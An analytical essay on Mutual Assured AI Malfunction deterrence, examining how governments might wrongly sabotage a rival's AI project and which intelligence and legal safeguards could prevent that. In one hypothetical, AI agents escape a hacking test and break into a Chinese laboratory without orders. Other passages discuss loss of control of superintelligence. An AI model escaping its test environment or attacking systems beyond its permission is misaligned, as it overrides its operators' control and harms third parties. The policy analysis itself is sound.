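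In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran replies that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes. A deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The newspaper's Arabic edition reports that Grossi said in October he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the sites.

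By late November 2026 the United States was relying on sanctions and a blockade, though it had been considering new strikes early that month. Satellite images may show trucks outside the tunnels at Isfahan, but without inspectors nobody outside Iran can check what the trucks are carrying.

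## How a state could wrongly decide to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that great powers should deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work. The comparison is a good one because a government following MAIM would also have to judge from intelligence whether a foreign project that had not yet done any harm was dangerous enough to attack. It would usually have less evidence than American intelligence agencies had about Iran.

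### How MAIM is supposed to work

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates only if its rival uses nuclear weapons, whereas under MAIM it attacks the rival's AI project before anyone has used the result, which makes the attack preventive. The attack might begin with covert interference in a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects such attacks to defeat its bid for dominance, none should make one.

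Hendrycks and his co-authors fear superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled a superintelligence might invent new weapons so fast that nobody could resist it, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. They expect both dangers to become acute during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without humans and design their own successors. They do not want states to attack ordinary AI services, and recommend that governments learn to distinguish these from destabilising projects. They also compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, because both are inputs that governments can track.

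### Four beliefs behind an attack

Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, a government has to believe that the project exists, that it is near a dangerous threshold, that its owners seek dominance or will lose control of it, and that sabotage would work. The sabotage is a mistake if any of these beliefs is false. As an illustration, if each belief has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

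In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, the analysts are right that the chips exist but wrong about their purpose. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes them look less advanced than they are. A company raising money, or a government that wants to seem formidable, may instead exaggerate its progress. Saddam Hussein's vagueness about his weapons shows that seeming more capable can invite an attack.

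It is also hard to tell when a project is near the threshold. AI systems already help with AI research, and that research could gradually become fully autonomous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because the leading state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by themselves would clearly be over the line, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. This is a fair answer for the extreme case, but a frightened government will want to act earlier, when human researchers are still involved and the evidence is ambiguous.

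A state could also overestimate the danger of the threshold itself. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that advanced AI could let one state disarm another that has well-protected nuclear forces. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network, while the attacker can't rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right, the leader in AI would become richer and better armed but still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. An attack meant to prevent conquest would then be a mistake, even if analysts had described the AI project perfectly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. They may be right about how governments would behave, even if the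 danger isn't real.

Intentions are hard to read partly because American AI projects belong to competing private companies. An analyst in Beijing would have to work out what a company planned, whether Washington would allow it, and what Washington would do with the result. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The analyst could read that as American strategy, a sales pitch or a warning. Even a spy who learned a company's intentions might not find out whether it would lose control of a future system, because the developers themselves may not know.

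Hendrycks and Khoja largely avoid the question of intentions. They argue that Russia, for example, would never rely on an American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully, so rivals may treat the attempt to build one as an act of war. Israeli planners reasoned similarly about Iran when they treated its ability to make enough material for a bomb as the danger. This reasoning makes the analyst's job easier, but it also makes a government with no plan to dominate anyone as legitimate a target as one with such a plan.

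Even a government that is right about the project may be wrong about what sabotage would achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja have some good evidence that sabotage could work. The most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, object that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 delayed its nuclear programme by only about six months, though its plants were much harder to replace than a rented data centre. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, adds that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its programme, which is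 about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid one.

### What outsiders can see

Uranium enrichment needs special plants and produces material that inspectors can weigh, which helped American agencies estimate how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Nobody can estimate how long a rival would need to build a superintelligence from its stock of chips, because we don't know how many chips it takes or whether more chips would be enough.

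| Evidence | Nuclear weapons programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Uranium and plutonium, with few other uses | Chips and electric power, with thousands of other uses |
| Sites | A few specialised plants | Many data centres, most of them commercial |
| Measure of progress | Amount and enrichment of the uranium | Algorithms and test results known mainly to the developer |
| Hardest part to see | Weapon design by small teams | Internal use of models, and the purpose of a training run |
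| Final product | Material that nobody can copy | A computer file that staff or thieves can copy |

Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions, training the next model or running automated researchers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, explain that inspection would be difficult because civilian and military uses of AI are closely mixed and often identical. Inspectors who saw enough to tell them apart would therefore also learn the host's commercial and military secrets.

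Algorithms are even harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it said it had developed for far less money than comparable American models. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report that Arnold quotes. An agency that had counted only chips would have underestimated DeepSeek, and might then overcorrect by suspecting a hidden breakthrough wherever it saw a modest data centre.

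AI research therefore resembles weaponization more than enrichment, since small groups can do the decisive work indoors with ordinary equipment. But American agencies could at least treat Iranian work on a nuclear warhead as strong evidence of intent, whereas an AI company that automates its research may simply want to sell a better product.

The lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would, however, let a competent foreign service learn a good deal about a project from the inside, including how the staff use their models. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are many and badly guarded, while Chinese firms work closely with a state that watches its own people. If so, Washington is more likely than Beijing to have to guess what its rival is doing. But a spy who can read a laboratory's research plans to check for danger can also copy them, so companies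 have good reason to tighten security, even though this might prevent a rival from seeing that a project is harmless.

### What one report is worth

The following invented figures illustrate how much a single alarming report should change a government's mind. Suppose that 5 per cent of the foreign projects an agency watches are close to a dangerous threshold. Its methods detect 90 per cent of those but also raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

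Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The agency reports 45 of the dangerous projects and 95 of the harmless ones as dangerous, 140 in all. A reported project therefore has a 45 in 140 chance, or 32 per cent, of being dangerous. An official who hears that the method is "90 per cent accurate" may well assume that the chance is 90 per cent. The actual chance is much lower because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones.

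Suppose that a second, independent source with the same error rates looks at the 140 reported projects. It should also report about 40 of the 45 dangerous ones and only 9 or 10 of the 95 harmless ones, so a project reported by both sources has an 81 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the second report comes from the same informant as the first, it will repeat both his correct reports and his mistakes, and the chance stays at 32 per cent. The series of reports that all came from Curveball had this problem. If there is an even chance that the second report repeats the first, and the official can't tell whether it does, the figure is 45 per cent.

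Repeated checking also makes a false alarm more likely. If an agency reviews a harmless project every month and each review has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 72 per cent. Officials who hear about the alarm but not about the reviews that found nothing will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

An analyst's initial suspicion matters as much as the reports. An analyst who starts at 50 per cent will reach 90 per cent after one report, while one who starts at 5 per cent will reach 32 per cent after the same report. In a race that both governments describe as decisive for their security, analysts will probably start much closer to 50 per cent. That might be justified, but their conclusion would then rest mostly on the presumption, as it did with Iraq.

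### When an attack would be worth the risk

A government should attack only if the harm it expects to avert is greater than the costs it will bear in any case plus the expected cost of hitting a harmless project. In symbols, the condition is:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the project is dangerous, *s* is the probability that sabotage would stop it, and *H* is the harm if nobody stops it. *C* is the burden on the attacker whether or not the project is dangerous, including the risk of retaliation. *W* is the additional harm from attacking a harmless project, such as damage to people who relied on the data centre or the rival starting a secret project in response.

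Suppose, again for illustration, that *H* is 100, *s* is one half, *C* is 10 and *W* is 30. After one report, *p* is 32 per cent, so the expected benefit is 16 and the expected cost is about 30, and the government should hold back. After two independent reports, the expected benefit is about 40 and the expected cost is about 16, so an attack passes the test. The expected benefit and cost are equal when *p* is 50 per cent.

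But supporters of MAIM think a rival's superintelligence could end their country's independence, which is much worse than 100 on this scale. If *H* is 1,000, a probability of about 7.5 per cent is enough to justify an attack, so a single report would do. If *H* is 2,000, the required probability is below 4 per cent. That is lower than the agency's starting estimate of 5 per cent, so the rule would favour an attack before anyone had reported anything. A leader who believes the stakes are that high has little use for intelligence about the particular project, much as Trump had little use for the judgment on Iran's intentions.

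The expected harm from an attack may rise with the stakes, however. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If an attack has a one in five chance of starting a war as bad as the rival's superintelligence would be, and *H* is 2,000, the risk of war adds 400 to the expected harm. One report then no longer justifies an attack (a benefit of about 320 against a harm of about 430), but two independent reports still do, so the decision again depends partly on the evidence.

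Cheap, covert sabotage removes much of this restraint. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, notes that if an attack costs almost nothing, a state has little reason not to try it, even when the chance of success is tiny. A government that expects nobody to trace the attack will expect little retaliation. It is therefore most likely to act on a false alarm when it can use methods that are hard to trace.

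The rule compares attacking with doing nothing, but a government can usually also wait for better evidence. If a recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a government with one report has time to look for a second. If a breakthrough arrives in days, as Arnold fears, waiting would be dangerous, but the government would have had little chance of detecting it in time. *H* should also count only the harm that sabotage prevents permanently or during the delay it causes.

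### An attack with no obvious author

Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but quieter attacks may be much harder to trace. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, could make tracing them harder still. In one hypothetical case, an American company is testing its agents' hacking ability during a crisis over Taiwan when some of them escape the test and break into a Chinese AI laboratory. Nobody ordered the attack, and at first even the company does not know that its agents are responsible.

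Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American company within days and reasonably take it for the start of a sabotage campaign. The company could truthfully say that its agents had acted without orders, but its statement would be very weak evidence, because a government hiding deliberate sabotage would say the same thing.

Investigators of such an attack have to find out which machines it came from, who runs them, and whether any person intended it. Technical traces help mostly with the first two. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI systems might become attackers with no clear operator, which would leave the victim unsure whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who the saboteur might be. That may hold for a state deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but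 it does not help a victim decide whether to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, but the rival can hardly understand a warning if it doesn't know who sent it.

Training runs fail and equipment breaks for ordinary reasons, which adds to the confusion. Stuxnet was designed to make Iran's engineers blame faulty parts. Under MAIM, an AI company that expects sabotage could easily make the opposite mistake and blame sabotage for an accident.

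If agents did escape from a test, foreign governments would also have more reason to fear that the developer might one day lose control of a superintelligence. But the escape would be weak evidence that this was about to happen, and officials under pressure may mistake the possibility for an imminent threat.

### Would MAIM make such mistakes more common?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early. They deny that MAIM is to blame, arguing that governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to attack them anyway. In their view, MAIM gives this rivalry some order because states would tell each other what they could not accept, start with mild sabotage rather than missiles, and agree on ways to check data centres.

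This reply is persuasive if governments are heading towards sabotage without encouragement. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Wildeford's co-author Delaney estimates how likely that is. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act and delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 per cent. Delaney makes plain that these figures are his own guesses. The first concerns what China would expect, which he notes is not quite the same as what would happen, so a Chinese attack based on a false alarm would count towards the 25 per cent.

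Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, warned with his colleagues in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he sees less sign of danger so far, because neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive moment. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance lets one state dominate the other. If he is right, a doctrine of preventive sabotage might lead governments to look for an emergency they would not otherwise have seen.

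Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a lead of a few months could grow very quickly once AI systems were doing the research. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so the disagreement about speed remains open. The case for MAIM is strongest if progress is fast enough to be decisive, since rivals would otherwise have much less reason to attack, but slow enough for spies to follow it and collect a second report.

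*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. A government would then have to either do nothing or risk starting a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation.

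RAND's more recent work recommends almost the opposite. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening parts of the American AI industry so that no rival could expect an attack to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

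A state that took RAND's advice could look guilty to a rival that believed in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation after milder sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But almost anyone whose data centre has been attacked will protect it better and let fewer foreigners inside. Suppose 95 per cent of dangerous projects and 85 per cent of harmless ones would react this way. A government that was 32 per cent sure a project was dangerous before first sabotaging it should be only about 34 per cent sure after seeing this reaction. If it treats the reaction as proof, it will repeat the mistake of the analysts who took Iraq's secrecy in 2002 as a sign of hidden weapons, but with evidence that its own attack produced.

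## Which safeguards could prevent a mistaken attack on an AI project

The analysts who took Iraq's secrecy as proof of hidden weapons had no common rules requiring them to check that conclusion. Analysts now have several such rules, and a hypothetical case can show which would still help if the target were an AI laboratory.

In a hypothetical case, an American intelligence agency reports that a Chinese laboratory has secretly begun a run meant to let AI improve itself without human direction. An engineer at a company that supplies the laboratory's cooling equipment says a friend there told him that "the machines do the research now". Satellite images show the data centre giving off about a third more heat than in the spring. In an intercepted message, a manager tells most of a research team to stay at home. Officials who believe in MAIM want to corrupt the run with a cyberattack within ten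 days.

### Agreeing what would count

People have to agree on what the report claims before they can judge whether it is true. AI systems already write code and run experiments in many laboratories, so "without human direction" could describe routine work or an emergency. A usable definition might cover only projects in which AI systems choose, run and judge nearly all the experiments used to develop their successor, on more than a stated number of chips, with nobody approving the steps. The engineer's remark is weak evidence that a project meets this definition, because his friend could have said it about a laboratory where people still choose the experiments.

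The agencies could apply such a definition in minutes, but they would need months to agree on it, so they have to write it before an alarm. Anyone who drafts it after an alarm will also know which answer the White House wants. The agencies should put the definition in the main text and say what it leaves out, because many readers in 2007 missed the footnote that excluded Iran's declared enrichment.

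States can publish the definition even if they keep everything else secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, and a laboratory can hardly respect a limit it doesn't know about. Even with a public definition, a president could attack a project that doesn't meet it, and a rival could stop just short of meeting it.

### Checking the sources

Reviewers would next ask whether the friend exists, what he could see, when he told his story, and whether the manager's message confirms that story or was its source. They would also ask whether Beijing might have planted the report, perhaps to appear further ahead than it is or to find out how the Americans would get into its networks.

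In the spring of 2026, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report, issued during the war with Iran, warned that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises the CNN account, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

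The account comes from anonymous sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the account is broadly right, a basic source check takes hours and can stop an operation already under way. But officials made the check only at the last moment, and nobody seems to have been required to make it. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation. The formatting also did harm, because commanders are used to trusting documents in that format.

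In the invented case, a reviewer should therefore ask for the engineer's own words. He may have said that the machines do the research, and a chatbot or a hurried officer may have changed this to "a run meant to let AI improve itself". Finding his original words takes an afternoon, but contacting him again without exposing him could take weeks. A commander or adviser can skip both steps by acting on the raw report.

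### How likely, and what else it could be

With the invented error rates used earlier for a single alarming report, the chance that this laboratory is near a dangerous threshold is about 32 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. Including the word and the number takes no time, can be done in secret, and keeps the written report from reaching the president as a fact. The president could still order an attack, since an unlikely disaster may be worth preventing, and an adviser could still leave out the number when speaking.

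The other 68 per cent matters as well, because the innocent explanations call for different responses.

| Explanation | What would point to it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement without human direction | Staff hardly log in, yet new versions keep appearing | Find a second source and prepare to act |
| Commercial training | Customers are testing a new product | None |
| Defensive work | The systems are attacking copies of the laboratory's own networks | Improve American defences |
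| Bluff | The laboratory is raising money, or the story reached foreigners very easily | Ignore it |
| Accident | Staff are trying to stop the run | Offer help, and do not interfere |

The extra heat is consistent with every explanation in the table. The empty offices are consistent with the feared one, self-improvement, but also with an accident, a leak inquiry or a burst pipe. The engineer's remark is the only evidence that favours self-improvement by much, and it is hearsay.

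Officials in a hurry are most likely to forget the possibility of an accident, which is also the case in which sabotage could do the most harm. If the laboratory's systems have started work that nobody ordered, its engineers need their monitoring tools and access controls, which a cyberattack might disable. A small team could work through the table in two or three days. Experiments on structured techniques give little reason to trust the final probabilities these techniques produce, but the team needs only to consider the explanations in the table and ask what evidence would distinguish them. Its managers can still skip the exercise by deciding that there is no time.

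### Dissent inside a small circle

Suppose specialists at the Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, think the heat from a data centre suggests it is more likely being used to answer customers' questions than to train a model. The president should hear this from them, with their reasons, and should be told that they know more about such machines than the agencies that disagree. Briefing him takes ten minutes, after perhaps two days of work by the specialists.

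Executive Order 12333, in force since the Reagan years, already gives the president something similar. It requires the National Security Council to send him a recommendation on each proposed covert action, "including all dissents". But these dissents are about whether to act, and an official can support an operation without knowing that engineers doubt the reason for it. The president can also change or waive the order.

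Secrecy weakens this step more than the earlier ones, because specialists cannot object to a judgment they have never seen, and the planners of a secret operation want as few people as possible to know about it. The CIA formed a red team on the Syrian reactor in 2007 without a leak, so a government can bring in a few sceptics if it wants to. They should know how AI laboratories work, which may mean giving someone from outside government a security clearance in advance.

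### What the law on covert action requires

Under American law, a covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Before one begins, the president must sign a written finding that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. In an emergency, he can approve the operation before signing a finding, but someone must record his decision in writing at once and he must sign the finding within 48 hours. A finding must name the agencies taking part. It cannot authorise an operation that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or an American statute.

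The president must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential, he can tell only eight members: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give his reasons in writing, and after 180 days he must let the full committees see the finding or explain why not. The law also recognises that a president may give no advance notice, in which case he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress has never specified how many days that means. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran in which he ordered the CIA director not to inform Congress, and members learned of the sales from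 the press ten months later.

None of these rules sets a standard of evidence. A president could sign a finding based on the cooling engineer's story and still comply with all of them. Members cannot veto the operation, but they can object, request the underlying intelligence (which the agencies must generally hand over) and later refuse to fund it. Their scrutiny could still expose a weak case, because someone who isn't invested in the plan may ask how many sources there are.

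Congressional oversight works less well when only eight members know about a programme. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator John Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff about what he had heard. A senator briefed under the same restrictions about an AI training run would have much the same difficulty assessing it.

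The armed forces can conduct some secret cyber operations without a presidential finding. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military operations in cyberspace count as "traditional military activity", which the definition of covert action excludes. This applies if, for example, the president or the defense secretary has directed the operation in order to deter or defend against an attack. The secretary must notify the defense committees in writing of sensitive operations, such as those likely to provoke retaliation, but can do so up to 48 hours afterwards. Lawyers could dispute whether disabling a commercial laboratory in peacetime belongs in this category, but the government's own lawyers would settle the question in secret.

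So Congress might learn of a cyberattack before it began if the CIA carried it out, but only two days after it ended if Cyber Command did. This gives an administration that wants to avoid questions a reason to use Cyber Command. Congress could close part of the gap by requiring a one-page summary of the intelligence behind every covert action finding and every order for a sensitive military cyber operation against a country at peace with the United States. The page would give the probability, the main sources, the best alternative explanation and any dissent. Writing it would add a few hours at most.

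Publication is the only listed safeguard that cannot be used during a covert operation, because it would warn the laboratory and might expose the engineer. It also seems to be the safeguard that mattered most to George W. Bush in 2007. A government can still publish its definition and its general view of foreign AI projects beforehand. It can also promise to publish the grounds for an attack afterwards, but a president may not feel bound by that promise, and the laboratory would already be damaged.

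| Safeguard | Error it catches | Time needed | Who can bypass it | Works in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Taking ordinary automation for the feared run | Months beforehand, minutes on the day | The president | Yes |
| Source and deception check | A false, repeated or garbled report | Hours for the basics, weeks to reach a source | Anyone acting on raw reports | Yes |
| Stated probability | Treating a suspicion as a fact | Minutes | Officials speaking aloud | Yes |
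| Alternatives | Right facts, wrong purpose | Two or three days | Managers who plead haste | Yes |
| Dissent shown to the president | A majority that knows less than the minority | A day or two | Whoever controls access to him | Only if the right experts have clearance |
| Notice to legislators | A case that fails simple questions | Hours | The president or the defense secretary | Yes, but weakly |
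| Publication | Claims that outsiders can disprove | Days to weeks | The president | No |

The source check and the search for alternatives would probably do the most to protect this laboratory, because they address the two most likely mistakes and can easily be done within ten days. Unfortunately, nobody outside the executive branch can require either.

### An estimate that is ready before the alarm

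A full National Intelligence Estimate would be too slow for a president who has to decide within a week or two. An estimate typically takes three to six months, and the lead among AI models has recently changed hands about every seven weeks, so the leading system could change two to four times between the request and the approved text. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a new leader on public tests may be no closer to doing research without people, and a data centre's location would not change in seven weeks. Even so, an estimate that describes the laboratory as it was months earlier would be of little use to the president.

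The agencies could instead keep a standing estimate. A small team under the National Intelligence Council would write a full assessment once, with the definition, the main sources and the remaining disagreements, and update it every month. When the report about the laboratory arrived, the team would only have to judge how much it changed the estimate. American officials drafted an estimate in half an hour during the Suez crisis because the question was narrow, and a standing estimate would narrow most questions. The updates could follow an existing rule in ICD 203, under which ODNI expects recurrent products to note any changed judgment but does not require them to repeat the reasons for the rest.

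The most useful safeguard would be a list of indicators agreed in advance, with a weight for each. Analysts might watch how many experiments people still approve, whether researchers have lost access to their own project, and whether a company has stopped renting out computing power. Suppose analysts think 5 per cent of similar laboratories are near the threshold, and that each of three independent signs is three times as common at those laboratories as at the others. If all three signs appear, the chance that the laboratory is near the threshold rises to about 59 per cent. If all three have the same ordinary cause, such as a move to a new building, they count as one sign, and the chance is only about 14 per cent.

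Analysts could measure how often harmless AI projects show the supposed warning signs. American companies also automate their research, build data centres and restrict access to secret projects, and officials can ask them what they are doing. If half of these companies show a particular sign, analysts should rank it near the bottom of their list of indicators. They had no such comparison for Iraq, because no friendly country was running a hidden weapons programme under sanctions. The comparison may mislead if Chinese laboratories work differently, and the team would have to repeat it fairly often as methods change.

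Indicators can also make a false alarm worse. In 1981 the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, in an operation called RYaN. Officers in London had to count the lighted windows in government buildings at night and watch for blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was working for the British, later described colleagues who reported alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Every item on the list was a sign of war, and hardly anyone had an incentive to report that a sign was absent. A standing estimate for AI would also need indicators that lower suspicion, such as a product launch that explains the extra computing, and analysts would have to report them as faithfully as the others.

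### What China's leaders would hear

China's leaders could make the same mistake about an American laboratory, and far less is publicly known about how they would decide. The Ministry of State Security collects civilian intelligence, and the armed forces have their own intelligence bureau. Both report to the leadership through Communist Party bodies. Xi Jinping chairs the most important of these, including the Central Military Commission and the National Security Commission, which the Party set up in 2013. The Party's General Office manages much of the paperwork that reaches him. Leaders also read confidential reports by journalists at the state news agency and papers from research institutes, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security.

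China has published nothing like ICD 203, has never released an intelligence estimate, and has no legislature that could demand one. Its analysts may still have rules on sources and dissent, since China would keep such rules secret. Its rival services and institutes may also give leaders several views of the same event. But analysts seem to have little reason to tell the leader that he is wrong about the Americans. In 1959 Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, after officials had reported enormous harvests that did not exist. Xi has removed many senior officers, including two former defence ministers, mostly on corruption charges.

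One Chinese false alarm is fairly well documented. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say none was coming. He told senators the following year that he was certain Trump had not intended to attack. American military exercises and a heated election campaign had apparently been enough to alarm Beijing, and the talk of preventive sabotage that would accompany MAIM might alarm it more.

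Safeguards in Washington would help even if Beijing had none. Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance in a given decade of attacking the other's AI industry by mistake, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent. If Washington cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 12 per cent. Most of the remaining risk would come from Beijing, and no American directive could reduce it.

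The risks are probably linked, which slightly strengthens the argument. A Chinese leader who thought that the Americans attacked on rumours would have more reason to strike first and would be more likely to mistake an equipment failure for sabotage. If he knew that they checked first, he might wait, but he might also conclude that he had a few safe weeks to finish something dangerous. To get the benefit, Washington would have to tell Beijing that it checks without saying exactly how long checking takes.

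### Inspection and the incident channel

Inspection would be the simplest way to find out what the laboratory is doing, but no agreement lets foreign inspectors into Chinese or American AI data centres, and one could not be negotiated in ten days. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "transparency into datacenters" to keep MAIM stable, and list adapting verification to changing AI among the hard problems of deterrence. A modest scheme might only record how much computing each large run used and whether people were approving its steps. This would catch the mistake of taking commercial work for a bid for dominance. But the scheme cannot work in secret, needs the host's consent, and does not cover sites the host has not declared. Governments can also ignore it, as the attacks on Iran in June 2025 suggest, since inspectors had been there almost every day beforehand.

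Asking the other government directly is easier. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

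In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were establishing the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to map out an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "strategic stability". Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Three days before the meeting, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts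 to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

These arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals slightly more transparent to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Either side can drop such measures at will, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

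In the invented case, an American official could use the channel to ask Beijing what the laboratory was doing. A plain denial would be no better evidence than Iraq's statement about its aluminium tubes, and asking would reveal American surveillance of the laboratory. A response that was hard to fake would be more useful. For example, Beijing might offer to pause the run for two days while the United States checked by satellite that the data centre was cooling. A commercial laboratory could probably accept such a pause, while a government racing to build superintelligence might refuse it. A refusal would still be weak evidence of such a race, since few governments like to stop work at a rival's request.

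The channel is better suited to accidents. If the laboratory's staff had lost control of the run, or if American AI agents had broken into a Chinese network without orders, a prompt call backed by technical records could reach the other side before it had settled on an explanation. But this works only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and said he declined. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking first.

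It also matters who answers the calls. In May an analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, said trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI talks because they already met regularly. Bessent's prominence suggests that this had not changed much by November. A trade official can pass on a message, but he is unlikely to know whether his own country's spies are inside the laboratory, and may not be told.

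The dialogue would be more useful if each side not only answered questions but also promised to announce training runs above a certain size. An unannounced run would then be more alarming and an announced one less so, which would give analysts a far better indicator than heat.

### The intelligence chief's second job

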